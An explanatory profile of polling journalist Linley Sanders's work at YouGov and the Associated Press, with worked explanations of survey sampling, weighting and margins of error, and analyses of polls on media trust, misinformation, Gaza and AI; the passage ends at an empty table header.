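# Linley Sanders: from data journalism at YouGov to reporting polls for the Associated Press

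## Sanders's career in outline, and how to read the polls

Linley Sanders is an American journalist who reports on opinion surveys. They worked first at YouGov, a company that polls people online, and since mid-2023 have written for the Associated Press (AP), a not-for-profit news cooperative. Much of their AP work draws on polls by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (the AP-NORC Center), a partnership between the AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Many newspapers, broadcasters and other outlets around the world carry AP stories, so these stories are one way survey findings on artificial intelligence (AI) reach the public.

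During the 2024 election campaign, Sanders and Thomson-DeVeaux (2024) explained for the AP why a poll can be accurate even though most readers have never taken part in one. The Colorado Sun, a local news site, reprinted the piece, as did the national broadcaster ABC News, under the headline *How a poll can represent your opinion even if you weren't contacted for it*. The AP says it reaches more than half the world's population every day, but that figure covers all its journalism and doesn't measure the audience of any one poll story. Headlines can also differ between outlets. On 15 September 2023, PBS News ran an AP story on Medicare drug prices under a headline about how little credit President Biden was getting, while Fortune's headline for what appears to be the same story was about Americans' overwhelming support for the policy.

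### From YouGov to the AP

Author pages and bylines give this outline:

- Early 2021, at the latest: Sanders is writing for YouGov. YouGov's *Linley Sanders*, an undated list of articles, includes pieces on the Reddit users who drove up GameStop's share price, on Biden's first policy proposals and on what Americans were giving up for Lent 2021.
- May and June 2023: the last YouGov articles appear. YouGov dates the final one, a test of how well people tell real headlines from fake ones, to 29 June.
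- 29 June 2023: an AP story on Republican support for Donald Trump after the classified-documents indictment is the earliest in PBS News' *Linley Sanders, Associated Press*. PBS prints the day without the year, but the indictment fixes it.
- July to November 2023: PBS News carries AP-NORC poll stories by Sanders on abortion bans, trust in the vote count, the state of democracy and the war in Gaza.
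- January to June 2024: Fortune's *Linley Sanders* has stories on income tax, electric cars and medical debt. One, in April, reports a Gallup poll about sleep, so the AP work is not confined to the AP's own surveys.
- March to October 2026: Fortune reprints fifteen more. Three concern AI: one on people who refuse to use it (14 April, with Matt O'Brien), one on students choosing "AI-proof" careers (27 April, with Jocelyn Gecker) and one on the pace of its development (8 October, with Barbara Ortutay).

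The last YouGov article and the first of these AP stories have the same date. Sanders was therefore writing for the AP by the end of June 2023, but the exact day of the move is unclear because YouGov could have published the article after Sanders left. Staff pages and bylines don't include Sanders's education, any job before YouGov, or the date Sanders started there.

Sanders's title at the AP is also unclear. Sanders is sometimes called the AP's polling editor, but AP-NORC's *Leadership and Staff*, in a copy from September 2026, gives that title to Amelia Thomson-DeVeaux, the co-author of the 2024 explainer. It lists Emily Swanson as the AP's director of public opinion research and does not list Sanders. The AP has had separate jobs for a polling editor and a polling reporter before. In 2019, when Swanson was polling editor, the Online News Association described that role as directing both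 questionnaire design and coverage, and its page on Hannah Fingerhut gave the title of polling reporter. The confusion may come from shared bylines, since four of the fifteen stories from 2026 name both Sanders and Thomson-DeVeaux.

Sanders's absence from the staff page is weak evidence about what Sanders does, because the only AP people listed are a managing editor, Swanson and Thomson-DeVeaux, and everyone in the junior group works for NORC. The evidence supports only the description "AP journalist who reports on polls." The evidence for Sanders's earlier role is firmer, since YouGov itself calls Sanders a "data journalist" who used to work in its U.S. news team.

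### Two ways to build a panel

When Sanders moved from YouGov to the Associated Press, the polling method behind her work also changed. YouGov and the AP-NORC Center both survey panels, standing groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time, but they recruit panel members differently.

YouGov uses an opt-in panel, meaning that members sign themselves up. Eastbury's *YouGov Research Methods* describes the company's procedure, mostly with British examples. YouGov recruits members through advertising and partnerships with websites, and records traits such as age and gender when they join. For a national survey, it selects members who together resemble the population on at least age, gender and region. It invites only them, which prevents people from entering through a link and voting twice. YouGov calls this method Active Sampling.

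NORC instead chooses households at random from a list of addresses. Its AmeriSpeak Panel, the source of the AP-NORC samples, is probability-based, which means that each household has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. According to NORC's *Technical Overview of the AmeriSpeak Panel* (2025), the main address list covers over 97 percent of U.S. households. In the first stage of recruitment, NORC sends postcards and letters, telephones where it has a number, and offers a modest payment. In the second, it draws a random sample of about one in five of the households that did not respond, sends them a courier package with a better offer, and has interviewers visit them. About 6 percent of households join at the first stage and 28 percent of those approached at the second. The visits are expensive, but they bring in people the first stage missed. Among active households recruited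 in the years when NORC ran the second stage, 39 percent joined through it.

Sanders and Thomson-DeVeaux simplify the method in their AP explainer when they write that random selection gives each household an equal chance of being chosen. In AmeriSpeak, every household's chance is known and above zero, but the chances differ because NORC deliberately draws more households from groups that are otherwise hard to recruit, including young adults and Hispanic and Black Americans. These unequal chances don't bias the results as long as NORC knows how much it raised each household's chance and corrects for it afterwards.

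Sanders and Thomson-DeVeaux make a modest claim for the random method, which is that there is "less certainty" that a sample represents the wider population when anyone can join a panel. Eastbury's defence of such panels is that every method has biases. He points out that telephone pollsters typically hear from fewer than 10 percent of the people they try to reach, and must still extrapolate to everybody else.

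AP-NORC's own figures give him some support. For the July 2026 poll, AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports that 24.9 percent of sampled households had joined the panel and that 29.7 percent of the members invited completed the survey, which gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent. NORC chooses whom to invite at random, but people decide for themselves whether to accept, so an AP-NORC poll also depends on the few who answer being like the many who do not. NORC is still in a better position than YouGov because it knows whom it asked and what chance each household had of being selected, and it follows up with a random share of those who did not reply. YouGov has no comparable list of the people who saw its advertisement and did not join.

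The difference probably matters more for some questions than for others. Eastbury concedes that an online survey would be the wrong tool for estimating how many people pay their income tax online, since everyone who takes it uses the internet. A question about who uses AI chatbots has much the same problem. AmeriSpeak partly avoids it by telephoning members who prefer that, but only 53 of the 1,165 people in the July poll took it by phone.

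### Weighting

However a pollster draws a sample, it includes too many people from some groups and too few from others. Pollsters correct this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more and others' less until the sample matches the population on chosen traits.

Eastbury gives the simplest case. Suppose women are 52 percent of the electorate and men 48 percent, but a survey of 1,000 people has 500 of each. YouGov would count the 500 women as 520 and the 500 men as 480, giving each woman a weight of 1.04 and each man 0.96. A real poll weights by several traits at once. In July 2026, AP-NORC used age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote, taking its targets from a federal household survey and the official election results.

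Weighting can correct a sample only on traits the pollster measures. If a sample has too many graduates, weighting by education corrects their share, but it doesn't help if the graduates who take surveys are more interested in politics, or more comfortable with technology, than other graduates. This limit applies to both kinds of panel, but an opt-in panel relies more on weighting because its members aren't randomly selected.

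Weights also cost precision. Take a population that is half graduates, and a sample of 100 with 80 graduates and 20 others. To restore the balance, each graduate must count as 0.625 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.5. Half of the final result now rests on the answers of 20 people, and if a few of those 20 happen to be unusual, the total moves a good deal. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted, randomly chosen people who would give the same precision. A standard approximation is

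effective sample = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample is 100² ÷ 156.25, or 64. The pollster's 100 interviews therefore give only the precision of 64. The ratio of 100 to 64, about 1.6, is the design effect. In Eastbury's example, the weights are so close to 1 that the same formula gives an effective sample of 998 out of 1,000, and weighting barely reduces the precision.

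### The margin of error, worked through

The margin of sampling error is the range within which a result may differ from the true population figure because the pollster asked only a sample. Pollsters usually give it at 95 percent confidence, meaning that if they repeated the survey many times, the range around the result would contain the population figure in about 95 cases out of 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, and a result near 50 percent, where the margin is widest, the formula is

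margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*) = 0.98 ÷ √*n*.

The AP-NORC poll behind the AP's October 2026 story on AI is a good test of the formula. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports interviews with 2,140 adults from the AmeriSpeak Panel between 24 and 28 September, and a margin of error of ±2.9 percentage points. The formula gives 0.98 ÷ √2,140 = 0.021, or ±2.1 points, so the published margin is more than a third wider.

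The design effect accounts for the gap. According to AP-NORC's methodology for July, its margin includes the design effect, and the September margin is too wide not to include it as well. A simple random sample with a margin of 2.9 points would need (0.98 ÷ 0.029)² people, or about 1,140. Dividing 2,140 by 1,140 gives a design effect of about 1.9. Because 2.9 is rounded, the effective sample could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 1,180, but in either case the poll is roughly as precise as a simple random sample half its size. Much of the lost precision comes from unequal weights. Some may also come from clustering, since NORC draws many of its addresses from a limited set of areas and neighbours tend to resemble one another.

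A bigger sample does not always make a poll much more precise. AP-NORC's *June 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports 3,040 interviews, 900 more than in September, but the margin of error, ±2.8 points, is hardly better. The effective sample is about 1,225. The June total included 544 people whom the pollsters had recontacted from a separate survey, the Jewish Youth Survey. Such interviews let researchers examine a small group closely, but for the national figures they must weight the group down to its true share of the population, which removes most of the added precision.

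| AP-NORC poll, 2026 | Interviews | Published margin | Margin if simple random | Effective sample | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 3,040 | ±2.8 | ±1.8 | about 1,225 | 2.5 |
| July | 1,165 | ±3.7 | ±2.9 | about 700 | 1.7 |
| September | 2,140 | ±2.9 | ±2.1 | about 1,140 | 1.9 |

News stories mostly report comparisons, and the headline margin of error is too small for those. In the July poll, the margin was ±5.4 points for Democrats, ±6.0 for Republicans and ±8.2 for independents. The margin on a gap between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so Democrats and Republicans in that poll had to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The same rule applies to change over time. If a question had appeared in both July and September, a 3-point shift among all adults would have meant little, because the margin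 on the difference was about 4.7 points.

The arithmetic looks the same for an opt-in sample, but it relies on the further assumption that the volunteers, after matching and weighting, answer as a random sample would. For either kind of panel, the margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled. It leaves out the effects of people refusing to take part, careless answers (AP-NORC discarded 83 interviews in July for faults such as rushing or skipping half the questions) and question wording.

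Readers can find the exact wording of each question in the topline, along with the overall results. The June topline from AP-NORC (2026) opens with the interview dates, the sample size and the margins of error by party. Headcount is an unreliable guide to a subgroup's margin of error. The 1,706 Democrats had a margin of ±4.1 points, while the 878 Republicans, about half as many, had ±4.6.

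## Survey journalism at YouGov

A data journalist at a polling company writes news stories based on its surveys. At YouGov these are short articles with charts, often published within days of the event or the poll. One round-up by Taylor Orth, a colleague of Sanders there, appeared two days after the last interview. The journalists may also help design the surveys. Under one of Sanders's articles, YouGov credits Orth and Carl Bialik with contributing "to this poll and its analysis."

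Sanders's subjects at YouGov varied widely. YouGov lists seven articles by Sanders between 8 and 24 May 2023, on trust in the media, book bans, music genres, pizza toppings, mass shootings, Representative George Santos and the remake of *The Little Mermaid*. Fewer than 1 percent of Americans named pepperoni as their least favourite pizza topping. In the polling on mass shootings, 13 percent said one in their own community had already affected them. YouGov's longer, undated list adds four articles on Donald Trump's indictment that spring and one on the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which Americans blamed mostly on the bank's executives.

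One survey can supply several stories, which helps explain the pace of publication. YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023), the topline for a January 2023 poll on AI, covers only five of the survey's 72 questions. Sanders's two most detailed articles of 2023 likewise drew on questions YouGov asked in the same week of April, though the articles came out more than seven weeks apart.

### Which news outlets Americans trust

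In *Trust in Media 2023*, a YouGov article dated 8 May 2023, Sanders reported how much Americans trusted 56 news sources, 11 of them social media platforms. YouGov surveyed 1,500 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 3 and 9 April. They could rate each source as very trustworthy, trustworthy, neither, untrustworthy or very untrustworthy, or say they were not sure.

Sanders ranked the sources by net trust, the share of people who call a source trustworthy or very trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy or very untrustworthy. CNN scored +7 because 40 percent trusted it and 33 percent distrusted it.

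A score near zero can mean that an outlet divides people or that few of them have a view of it. Fox News scored +3, because 38 percent trusted it and 35 percent distrusted it. Daily Kos, a political website, scored −1, but so few people in the April survey got news there that YouGov dropped it from another analysis. Most respondents probably had no opinion of it.

Net trust also has a wider margin of error than a single percentage. If *p* is the share who trust an outlet and *q* the share who distrust it, the margin for a simple random sample is

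margin = 1.96 × √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) ÷ *n*).

The margin of error for Fox News is ±4.3 points, or about ±5 after weighting, so its score of +3 is too close to zero to count as positive.

The Weather Channel scored highest, at +53, followed by PBS (+30), the BBC (+29) and *The Wall Street Journal* (+24). Six outlets, including the AP at +22, scored from +20 to +23, so close that their order means little. The differences between parties were much too large for chance to explain. CNN scored +55 among Democrats and −37 among Republicans, a gap of 92 points, and the gaps for MSNBC and *The New York Times* were 91 and 82. TheWrap covered the poll under the headline *Trust for CNN, MSNBC Split Along Party Lines* (2023).

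Sanders also had to explain why Fox News came fifth of six in the April poll when other YouGov data showed it was easily the most trusted television network. Fox News had recently cited that other data in an advertisement in *The New York Times*.

| Network | Trust it, figures in the Fox advertisement | Trust it, April 2023 poll |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 24% | 44% |
| CBS | 22% | 43% |
| NBC | 21% | 42% |
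| CNN | 22% | 40% |
| Fox News | 41% | 38% |
| MSNBC | 18% | 36% |

The advertisement's figures came from YouGov Profiles, a product that helps subscribers identify audiences. Sanders explained that Profiles combines data from several sources over a long period, and that YouGov had asked this question only of people who get their news from television, who tend to be older. Age alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Fox's own figure is about the same in both columns while every other network's roughly doubles. The questions and answer options also differed, which probably mattered a good deal.

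Sanders was also careful about interpreting change over time. All 22 outlets from the 2022 poll had a higher net score in 2023. Sanders wrote that Americans might have become more trusting, but that the questions before the trust questions had also changed, which could have raised every score.

### Telling real headlines from fake ones

For the article of 29 June, YouGov showed 1,516 adult citizens 20 headlines, ten real and ten fake, in random order and asked them which were real. The headlines came from the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, which psychologists led from the University of Cambridge had developed.

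In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose the headlines. To create the fake ones, they gave examples of conspiracy theories and misleading posts to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, and had it produce thousands of similar headlines. The real ones came from outlets that the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check had marked as least biased and very high on factual reporting. Four misinformation researchers then independently classified the 413 candidates, and the team kept the 289 that at least three of them classified correctly. A second panel cut these to 100, and 409 Americans took a trial version. The team used their answers to select 20 headlines that covered a range of difficulty and best separated strong performers from weak ones.

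Respondents to YouGov's survey scored 13 out of 20 on average, so they misjudged about a third of the headlines. That is only three points more than someone would average by guessing every time. A person who knew six of the answers and guessed the other 14 would also average 13. Yet 75 percent of respondents were very or somewhat confident that they could tell real news from fake.

Adults under 45 averaged 12 correct answers and older adults 15. Most of that gap came from the real headlines. The younger group recognised an average of six out of ten, and the older group eight. On the fake headlines, the averages were six and seven. An AP headline, "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms", was believed by 55 percent of the younger group and 72 percent of the older. Sanders concluded that younger people may suspect misinformation where there is none.

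Sanders also suggested that time online might help explain the age gap. Thirty percent of people who spent two hours a day or less online for recreation scored 17 or more, twice the share among those who spent nine hours or more. But younger people spend more time online, and Sanders compared groups on only one trait at a time, so her comparison does not show whether heavy users score lower than lighter users of the same age.

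Scores of 17 or more went to 33 percent of Democrats, 28 percent of independents and 14 percent of Republicans. Sanders noticed that people in both parties tended to believe headlines that suited their side. A real headline about America losing respect abroad was recognised by 82 percent of Republicans and 67 percent of Democrats. The headline dated from 2018, when Trump was president, but YouGov gave no dates and Joe Biden was in office when people answered.

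People who got news from the AP had the highest average score of any outlet's audience, at 16. Sanders was joining or had just joined the AP, but the result did not depend on one choice of measure, since AP readers came first or tied for first on all four that YouGov tried. YouGov disclosed that one of the 20 headlines was the AP's own, which is too few to explain a lead of three points over the national average. The survey cannot establish that reading the AP makes people better at the test, because most respondents used several sources and people who seek out a news agency probably follow the news closely anyway.

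### Criticism of the headline test

The published criticism concerns the Cambridge test more than Sanders's account of the results. Magda Osman, a Cambridge researcher who had no part in the study, thought the research was done well but questioned whether every headline was clearly real or fake. Her example in Scientific American's *How Susceptible Are You to Misinformation?* was "Democrats More Supportive than Republicans of Federal Spending for Scientific Research". This is true of the public, according to the Pew Research Center, but a reader who thinks of Congress could reasonably doubt it, because Republican politicians have at times spent more on certain kinds of research. In YouGov's survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans marked the headline as real, and some of the Republicans who did not may have been thinking of Congress.

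Rakoen Maertens, the lead developer, told Scientific American that the test is not fully reliable for individuals. Someone who scores 18 might be as resilient as someone who scores 20, though a person who scores 20 is probably better than one who scores 14. The warning is fair, but it doesn't address Osman's point about ambiguous headlines.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024) raise a broader objection in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, which cites the Cambridge paper but not YouGov's poll. They argue that a person's score in such studies depends partly on how the chosen claims fit what that person already believes, and on how far the person shares the biases of whoever decided what was true. Researchers who pick different claims could therefore find a different group to be gullible.

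The list of fakes partly supports this objection. Two of the ten disparage left-wingers by name, and none disparages right-wingers. More than half of Republicans believed each of those two, compared with fewer than 40 percent of Democrats. Replacing them with two invented slurs on conservatives would probably have produced a smaller party gap.

Maertens and colleagues had looked for this kind of bias by checking whether people with the same overall ability but different politics answered any headline differently. They found no such headline. But this check can miss a slant that runs through many headlines, because it measures ability from answers to those same headlines. It also used the 409 people in the trial, whom the team had recruited through a crowd-working site. YouGov's later results give a reason to doubt the finding, because Republicans did worse overall but beat Democrats by 15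 points on the headline about respect abroad.

The Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group that accuses misinformation researchers of censoring conservatives, objects that people saw headlines without context and that experts had narrowed the computer's output. Both points are correct, and the Cambridge paper discloses the experts' role. The group also alleges partisanship, based mostly on the laboratory's funders and other research, but this charge is weaker than the evidence from the headlines.

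In a larger 2025 study, 66,242 people in 24 countries took the same test. Generation Z, people with less education and conservatives again did worse, according to the University of British Columbia, although ScienceAlert reported that the differences were not large. The pattern is therefore not limited to YouGov's panel. But because both studies used the same test, they can't show whether different headlines would change the result.

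### Two early polls on AI

Sanders contributed to two YouGov articles on AI in 2023 but was not the lead author of either. The articles record public opinion when few people had tried a chatbot. By March 2026, 51 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about.

YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens from 24 to 27 January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Forty-six percent had heard of it, most of them only "a little". YouGov asked only this group whether they had used it, and 12 percent had, which is about 55 people, or 6 percent of all adults. But 23 percent said they used "AI tools" very or somewhat often, so many must have been thinking of something other than ChatGPT. YouGov's staff had begun asking ChatGPT for ideas about technology policies to include in a poll.

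The *Daily Survey* topline also shows how much weighting reduced the poll's precision. Weights ranged from 0.134 to 6.034, so one person's answers counted 45 times as much as another's. When weights average 1, the design effect is roughly 1 plus the square of their standard deviation, here 1 + 0.64², or 1.41. This widens the margin of error from ±3.1 points to the ±3.7 that YouGov published.

YouGov (2023) polled 1,500 people on the subject again from 20 to 23 May, the week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators to regulate AI. Nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted the government to regulate it somewhat or heavily, including 79 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent wanted no regulation. The article gives no earlier figure for comparison, so the poll doesn't show whether Altman's testimony changed any minds.

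YouGov did have an earlier figure for another question, whether advances in AI text generation would be good or bad for society.

| Effect on society | January 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 13% | 19% |
| Neither good nor bad | 23% | 24% |
| Bad | 36% | 34% |
| Not sure | 28% | 23% |

The margin of error for a change between the two polls is about 3.4 points for the "good" answers and 4.5 for the "bad" ones, so the rise in optimism was probably real, but the small fall in pessimism could easily be chance. Optimism rose by 10 points among people under 45 and even more, from 30 percent to 52 percent, among those who said they used AI tools at least somewhat often. That group was only about a quarter of each sample, though, and its makeup may have changed between January and May.

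## Reporting polls for the Associated Press

Sanders's earliest known AP story, written with Jill Colvin, is dated 29 June 2023. YouGov lists only one article by Sanders after 2 June, the headline test, so Sanders probably moved to the AP that month. PBS News, which carried the AP story, publishes only some of the AP's output, so an earlier AP byline could exist elsewhere.

The AP was expanding its polling team that summer. In *Job postings* (2023), a message sent to a mailing list for survey researchers on 17 August, Emily Swanson advertised for a news editor for polls and surveys and a reporter to explain the role of delegates in the 2024 primaries. PBS News had already carried six AP stories by Sanders, so Sanders did not join the AP through either vacancy. Swanson had once been the AP's only in-house polling specialist, according to the AP's *Emily Swanson named AP director of public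 opinion research*. When Swanson became director in about 2019, the job included managing two colleagues and a developer the AP had not yet hired.

### How a poll becomes a story

An AP-NORC poll reaches readers in five steps:

1. Staff of the AP and NORC design the questions. For the poll in AP-NORC's *May 2023 Methodology* (2023), which the two organisations paid for, NORC put the questions into a monthly survey that several clients share. People may therefore answer questions on unrelated subjects in the same sitting.
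2. NORC draws the sample and conducts the interviews. AP-NORC's *January 2026 Methodology* (2026) describes four days of interviewing, in English or Spanish, with a small payment for taking part.
3. Staff of both organisations analyse the answers.
4. AP-NORC publishes its own summary of the results.
5. AP reporters write a news story, usually adding interviews with named people.

AP-NORC says the two staffs work together on "every aspect of the research". Its staff page on Swanson lists the AP's share as questionnaire design, data analysis and "story development", but not interviewing. Neither page assigns any of these tasks to Sanders by name.

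AP-NORC's summary of a poll and the AP's story about it can differ considerably. NORC finished interviewing 1,220 adults on 26 June 2023, and both accounts appeared three days later. AP-NORC's *Half the public views Trump's handling of classified documents as illegal* (2023) led with the 53 percent of adults who thought Trump had broken the law, up from 47 percent in April, and described his popularity as steady. *GOP support for Trump dips slightly after classified documents indictment* (Colvin and Sanders, 2023) led with the drop in the share of Republicans who viewed Trump favourably, from 68 to 60 percent.

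Both accounts are accurate, but the AP's lead rests on weaker evidence. The story gives a margin of error only for all adults, ±3.9 points. If the margin for Republicans was about ±6, as it was in AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, the margin on the change since April was a little over 8 points, and the 8-point drop was just within it. Readers can learn from the word "slightly" that the drop was small, but not that it could be due to chance.

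### Democrats and the war in Gaza

NORC interviewed 1,239 adults between 2 and 6 November 2023, about a month after the Hamas attack on Israel. Barrow and Sanders (2023), in *Nearly half of Dems disapprove of Biden's response to Israel-Hamas war*, reported that 50 percent of Democrats approved of how President Biden was handling the conflict and 46 percent disapproved. AP-NORC's summary of the same poll, *Many Democrats sour on Biden's handling of the Israel-Palestine conflict* (2023), has the same main finding, but the two differ in what else they include. This comparison uses the AP story as printed in the Southeast Missourian, a local newspaper.

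| Result | AP-NORC summary | AP story |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats: 50% approve, 46% disapprove | Yes | Yes |
| Democrats who disapprove: 65% think the U.S. too supportive of Israel | Yes | Yes |
| All adults: 63% disapprove | Yes | No |
| Democrats wanting a less active U.S. role abroad: 15% in September, 35% in November | Yes | No |
| Democrats under 45: 65% disapprove | No | Yes |
| Nonwhite Democrats: 58% disapprove | No | Yes |

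The breakdown by age supports the story's claim of a "deep divide". Among Democrats aged 45 and over, 67 percent approved, so the two age groups were at least 32 points apart on disapproval. Even if each group had a margin of ±8 points, a gap of about 11 points would have been statistically significant. Democrats also differed by race, with 62 percent of white Democrats approving, but younger Democrats are less likely to be white, and neither account separates the effects of age and race. The AP story left out arguably the most striking result in the poll, a rise from 15 to 35 percent in the share of Democrats who wanted the country to do less abroad.

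Barrow and Sanders instead described a vote in Congress that week to censure Rashida Tlaib, a Palestinian American Democrat, and quoted four members of the public, two broadly behind Biden and two critical. The percentages don't show whether disapproval would lose Biden votes, but the critics' comments offer some evidence. Brie Williamson, 34, of Illinois, was ready to consider alternatives to Biden, but not a Republican. Peter Bennett, 72, of California, said he would vote for a stray dog over Donald Trump. These two interviews show that both reactions existed, but not how common either was.

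Sanders usually shares a byline. Fortune lists fifteen stories by Sanders from 2026, and Sanders is the only named reporter on three of them, about the Iran war, taxes and the World Cup. Nine of the others have at least one co-author besides Amelia Thomson-DeVeaux, the AP's polling editor. Those co-authors change with the subject, which suggests that Sanders often supplies the polling knowledge while a colleague supplies knowledge of the topic, though bylines don't show who did what. The subjects include summer heat, the cost of youth sports and trust in government. A story of 9 September reported that six in ten Americans did not believe the government on major issues. An earlier story, which Religion News Service carried in July 2025, reported that Americans wanted the government to deal with the cost of child care rather than with birth rates.

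### The rule on election polls

The AP limits how its reporters may use poll results meant to preview an election. Its Stylebook, a manual of usage and practice that journalists elsewhere also follow, gained a chapter on surveys in 2018. Under that chapter, such results "must never be the lead, headline or single subject of any story", no matter how good the poll is or how large a candidate's lead. Reporters may still use them as background.

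The AP's main reason for caution about pre-election polls, reproduced in the American Press Institute's *How to report on polls and surveys*, is that people answer them before everyone has voted and often change their minds. In Easton's *Updating our polling guidance* (2018), the AP's announcement of its polling chapter, the editor David Scott called good pre-election polls "intoxicating" for journalists and cited the 2016 election as a reminder that polls aren't perfect. *Will the polls be right in 2024?* (2024), an AP explainer published by ABC News without a byline, adds that focusing on these numbers can make them seem more important or reliable than they are.

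People change their minds about wars and taxes too, so the first reason applies to some extent to every poll. But an election poll, unlike a survey on taxes, is followed by a result, and readers will take the poll as a forecast of it.

The explainer also sets out when the AP will describe a candidate as "leading": only when the lead is more than twice the poll's margin of error. The factor of two comes from the arithmetic. When nearly everyone backs one of two candidates, a person who switches from one to the other lowers the first share and raises the second, so the lead moves by twice as much as either share. For two candidates close to 50 percent, the formula for net trust in the previous section becomes

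margin on the lead = 1.96 × √(1 ÷ *n*) = 2 × (0.98 ÷ √*n*),

which is exactly twice the ordinary margin. In a poll with a margin of ±3 points, a candidate at 48 percent against 45 is therefore not leading in the AP's sense. Undecided voters make the true figure slightly smaller than double, so the rule errs a little on the side of caution. The same test applied to the November 2023 poll shows why Barrow and Sanders were right to write of a split party. Democrats probably had a margin of at least ±5 points, and approval was ahead of disapproval by only 4.

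Sanders's coverage before the 2024 election mostly fits the rule. PBS News lists four of their stories between 21 October and 1 November, on the economy, fears of violence after the vote, Israel, and trust in the count, and none has a headline about who was ahead. A story from 16 August 2023 came closer to breaking the rule. Its PBS headline contrasted Trump's strong support among Republicans with the general election, which "could be a different story". The story was about how people felt about Trump rather than how they would vote, but many readers would have taken it as a hint about the result.

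### Asking voters why they voted

AP VoteCast is a survey designed to explain a vote rather than preview it. The AP developed it as an alternative to exit polls, in which interviewers question people as they leave polling places. The AP-NORC Center led the survey from 2017 to 2024, according to NORC's *Tracking the public's politics and preferences*. In 2024 it covered more than 120,000 voters. Swanson and colleagues on the AP's decision desk also used it, along with vote returns and past results, to judge when to declare a winner. PBS News lists six election stories by Sanders on 5 and 6 November 2024.

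For the 2025 elections, the AP used a different supplier, SSRS. According to *The Voter Poll by SSRS Methods Statement* (SSRS, 2025), the company ran the survey for the AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC, which prepared the questionnaire together. Each client could publish the results under its own name, and the AP called its version the AP Voter Poll.

Between 22 October and 4 November, SSRS surveyed 17,253 registered voters: 4,490 in California, 4,244 in New Jersey, 4,304 in New York City and 4,215 in Virginia. It reached people online and by telephone and added interviews with voters at selected precincts on election day. The AP had called exit polling an "archaic science" when it announced Swanson's promotion, so the precinct interviews were a partial return to a method it had given up.

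Sanders, Boak and Thomson-DeVeaux (2025) led with the finding that many voters had cast their ballots to oppose Trump or had considered him irrelevant to their choice. The sample was large, but it represented only three states and a city, so the poll could not measure the national mood. Kamala Harris had carried all four places in 2024, and opposition to Trump was probably more common there than in the country as a whole.

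Sanders also contributed to a story about the economy, according to Colorado Politics. PBS's copy, *Economy remains top concern for voters in 2025 election* (2025), is timestamped 7:37 p.m. Eastern time, when Californians were still voting. The story used preliminary poll answers, led with worries about high prices and scarce jobs, and left the results to the vote count.

### Reporting someone else's poll

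When another organisation has designed a survey, the AP must first decide whether to trust it. The Stylebook sets four tests:

- The pollster discloses the questions, the results and the method.
- The source has no stake in the outcome.
- The sample represents the population in question, usually through random selection and a correction for the kinds of people who seldom respond.
- The pollster reports the results in good time.

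AP journalists must not report a survey if the pollster or sponsor refuses to supply the information for these checks. They don't have to report every survey that passes. A story that relies heavily on a poll must include a short note on its method.

Under the third test, the opt-in online surveys that Sanders wrote up every week at YouGov would have needed special scrutiny at the AP. The 2018 chapter allows some such surveys after "thorough review" but encourages journalists to prefer probability-based ones. The AP consulted NORC and the Pew Research Center on the chapter. NORC sells probability-based surveys, so it had a commercial interest in this guidance, although the case for random selection doesn't depend on that interest.

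On 27 February 2026 the AP published *A new Gallup poll shows how Americans' sympathies have shifted*, with Sanders as the sole author. Gallup, which has polled Americans on the Middle East for decades, asked in a national survey whether they sympathised more with the Israelis or the Palestinians. Forty-one percent chose the Palestinians and 36 percent the Israelis. Three years earlier the Israelis had led by 54 percent to 31. According to Gallup's own report, another 4 percent sympathised with both sides equally, 9 percent with neither, and 10 percent had no opinion.

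The change over three years is much better established than the new Palestinian lead. The balance of sympathy moved by 28 points, from a 23-point Israeli lead to a 5-point Palestinian lead. But the Palestinian lead in Gallup's poll was not statistically significant, which at these levels would have required an effective sample of nearly 1,200 people. In the text that Religion News Service carried, the AP described both facts fairly, writing that sympathies had "shifted dramatically" and that support was now "about evenly balanced".

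Other outlets were less careful with the same numbers. *FingerLakes1.com*, a local site in New York State, began *Americans' sympathies shift in Israel-Palestinian conflict* (2026) by saying that Americans were now slightly more likely to side with the Palestinians, and only later explained that the difference was not significant. The Israeli site Ynet kept the AP's wording in the body of *Support for Israel hits historic low as Americans shift toward Palestinians*, but added a line above it saying that sympathy "now tilts toward Palestinians".

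The AP could not choose the wording, timing or answer options of Gallup's survey, but it gained comparable results going back to 2001. It could also add its own findings. In the version printed in The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, Sanders cited a late 2023 AP-NORC poll in which Democrats were divided over whether the United States was too supportive of Israel, and a 2024 poll in which Democratic voters were more likely to give the Israeli government "a lot" of responsibility for the war's escalation. These polls measured views on policy and blame rather than sympathy, so they help explain why Democrats' views moved but can't confirm how far.

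## AP stories on Americans and AI, 2025 to 2026

Sanders has shared a byline on at least six AP stories about AI. The first, in 2024, was about trust. The stories from early 2026 were about work and careers, and the two latest were about the environment and the speed of AI's development. The order of topics partly reflects what pollsters chose to ask, since most of the questions appeared in only one of these surveys. In YouGov's 2023 polls, more people already expected AI text generation to be bad for society than good. But the stories that compare levels of worry between years report an increase.

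The table lists the surveys behind all of them except the April 2026 story on "AI-proof" careers:

| Story | Co-author | Pollster | Interviews | Sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
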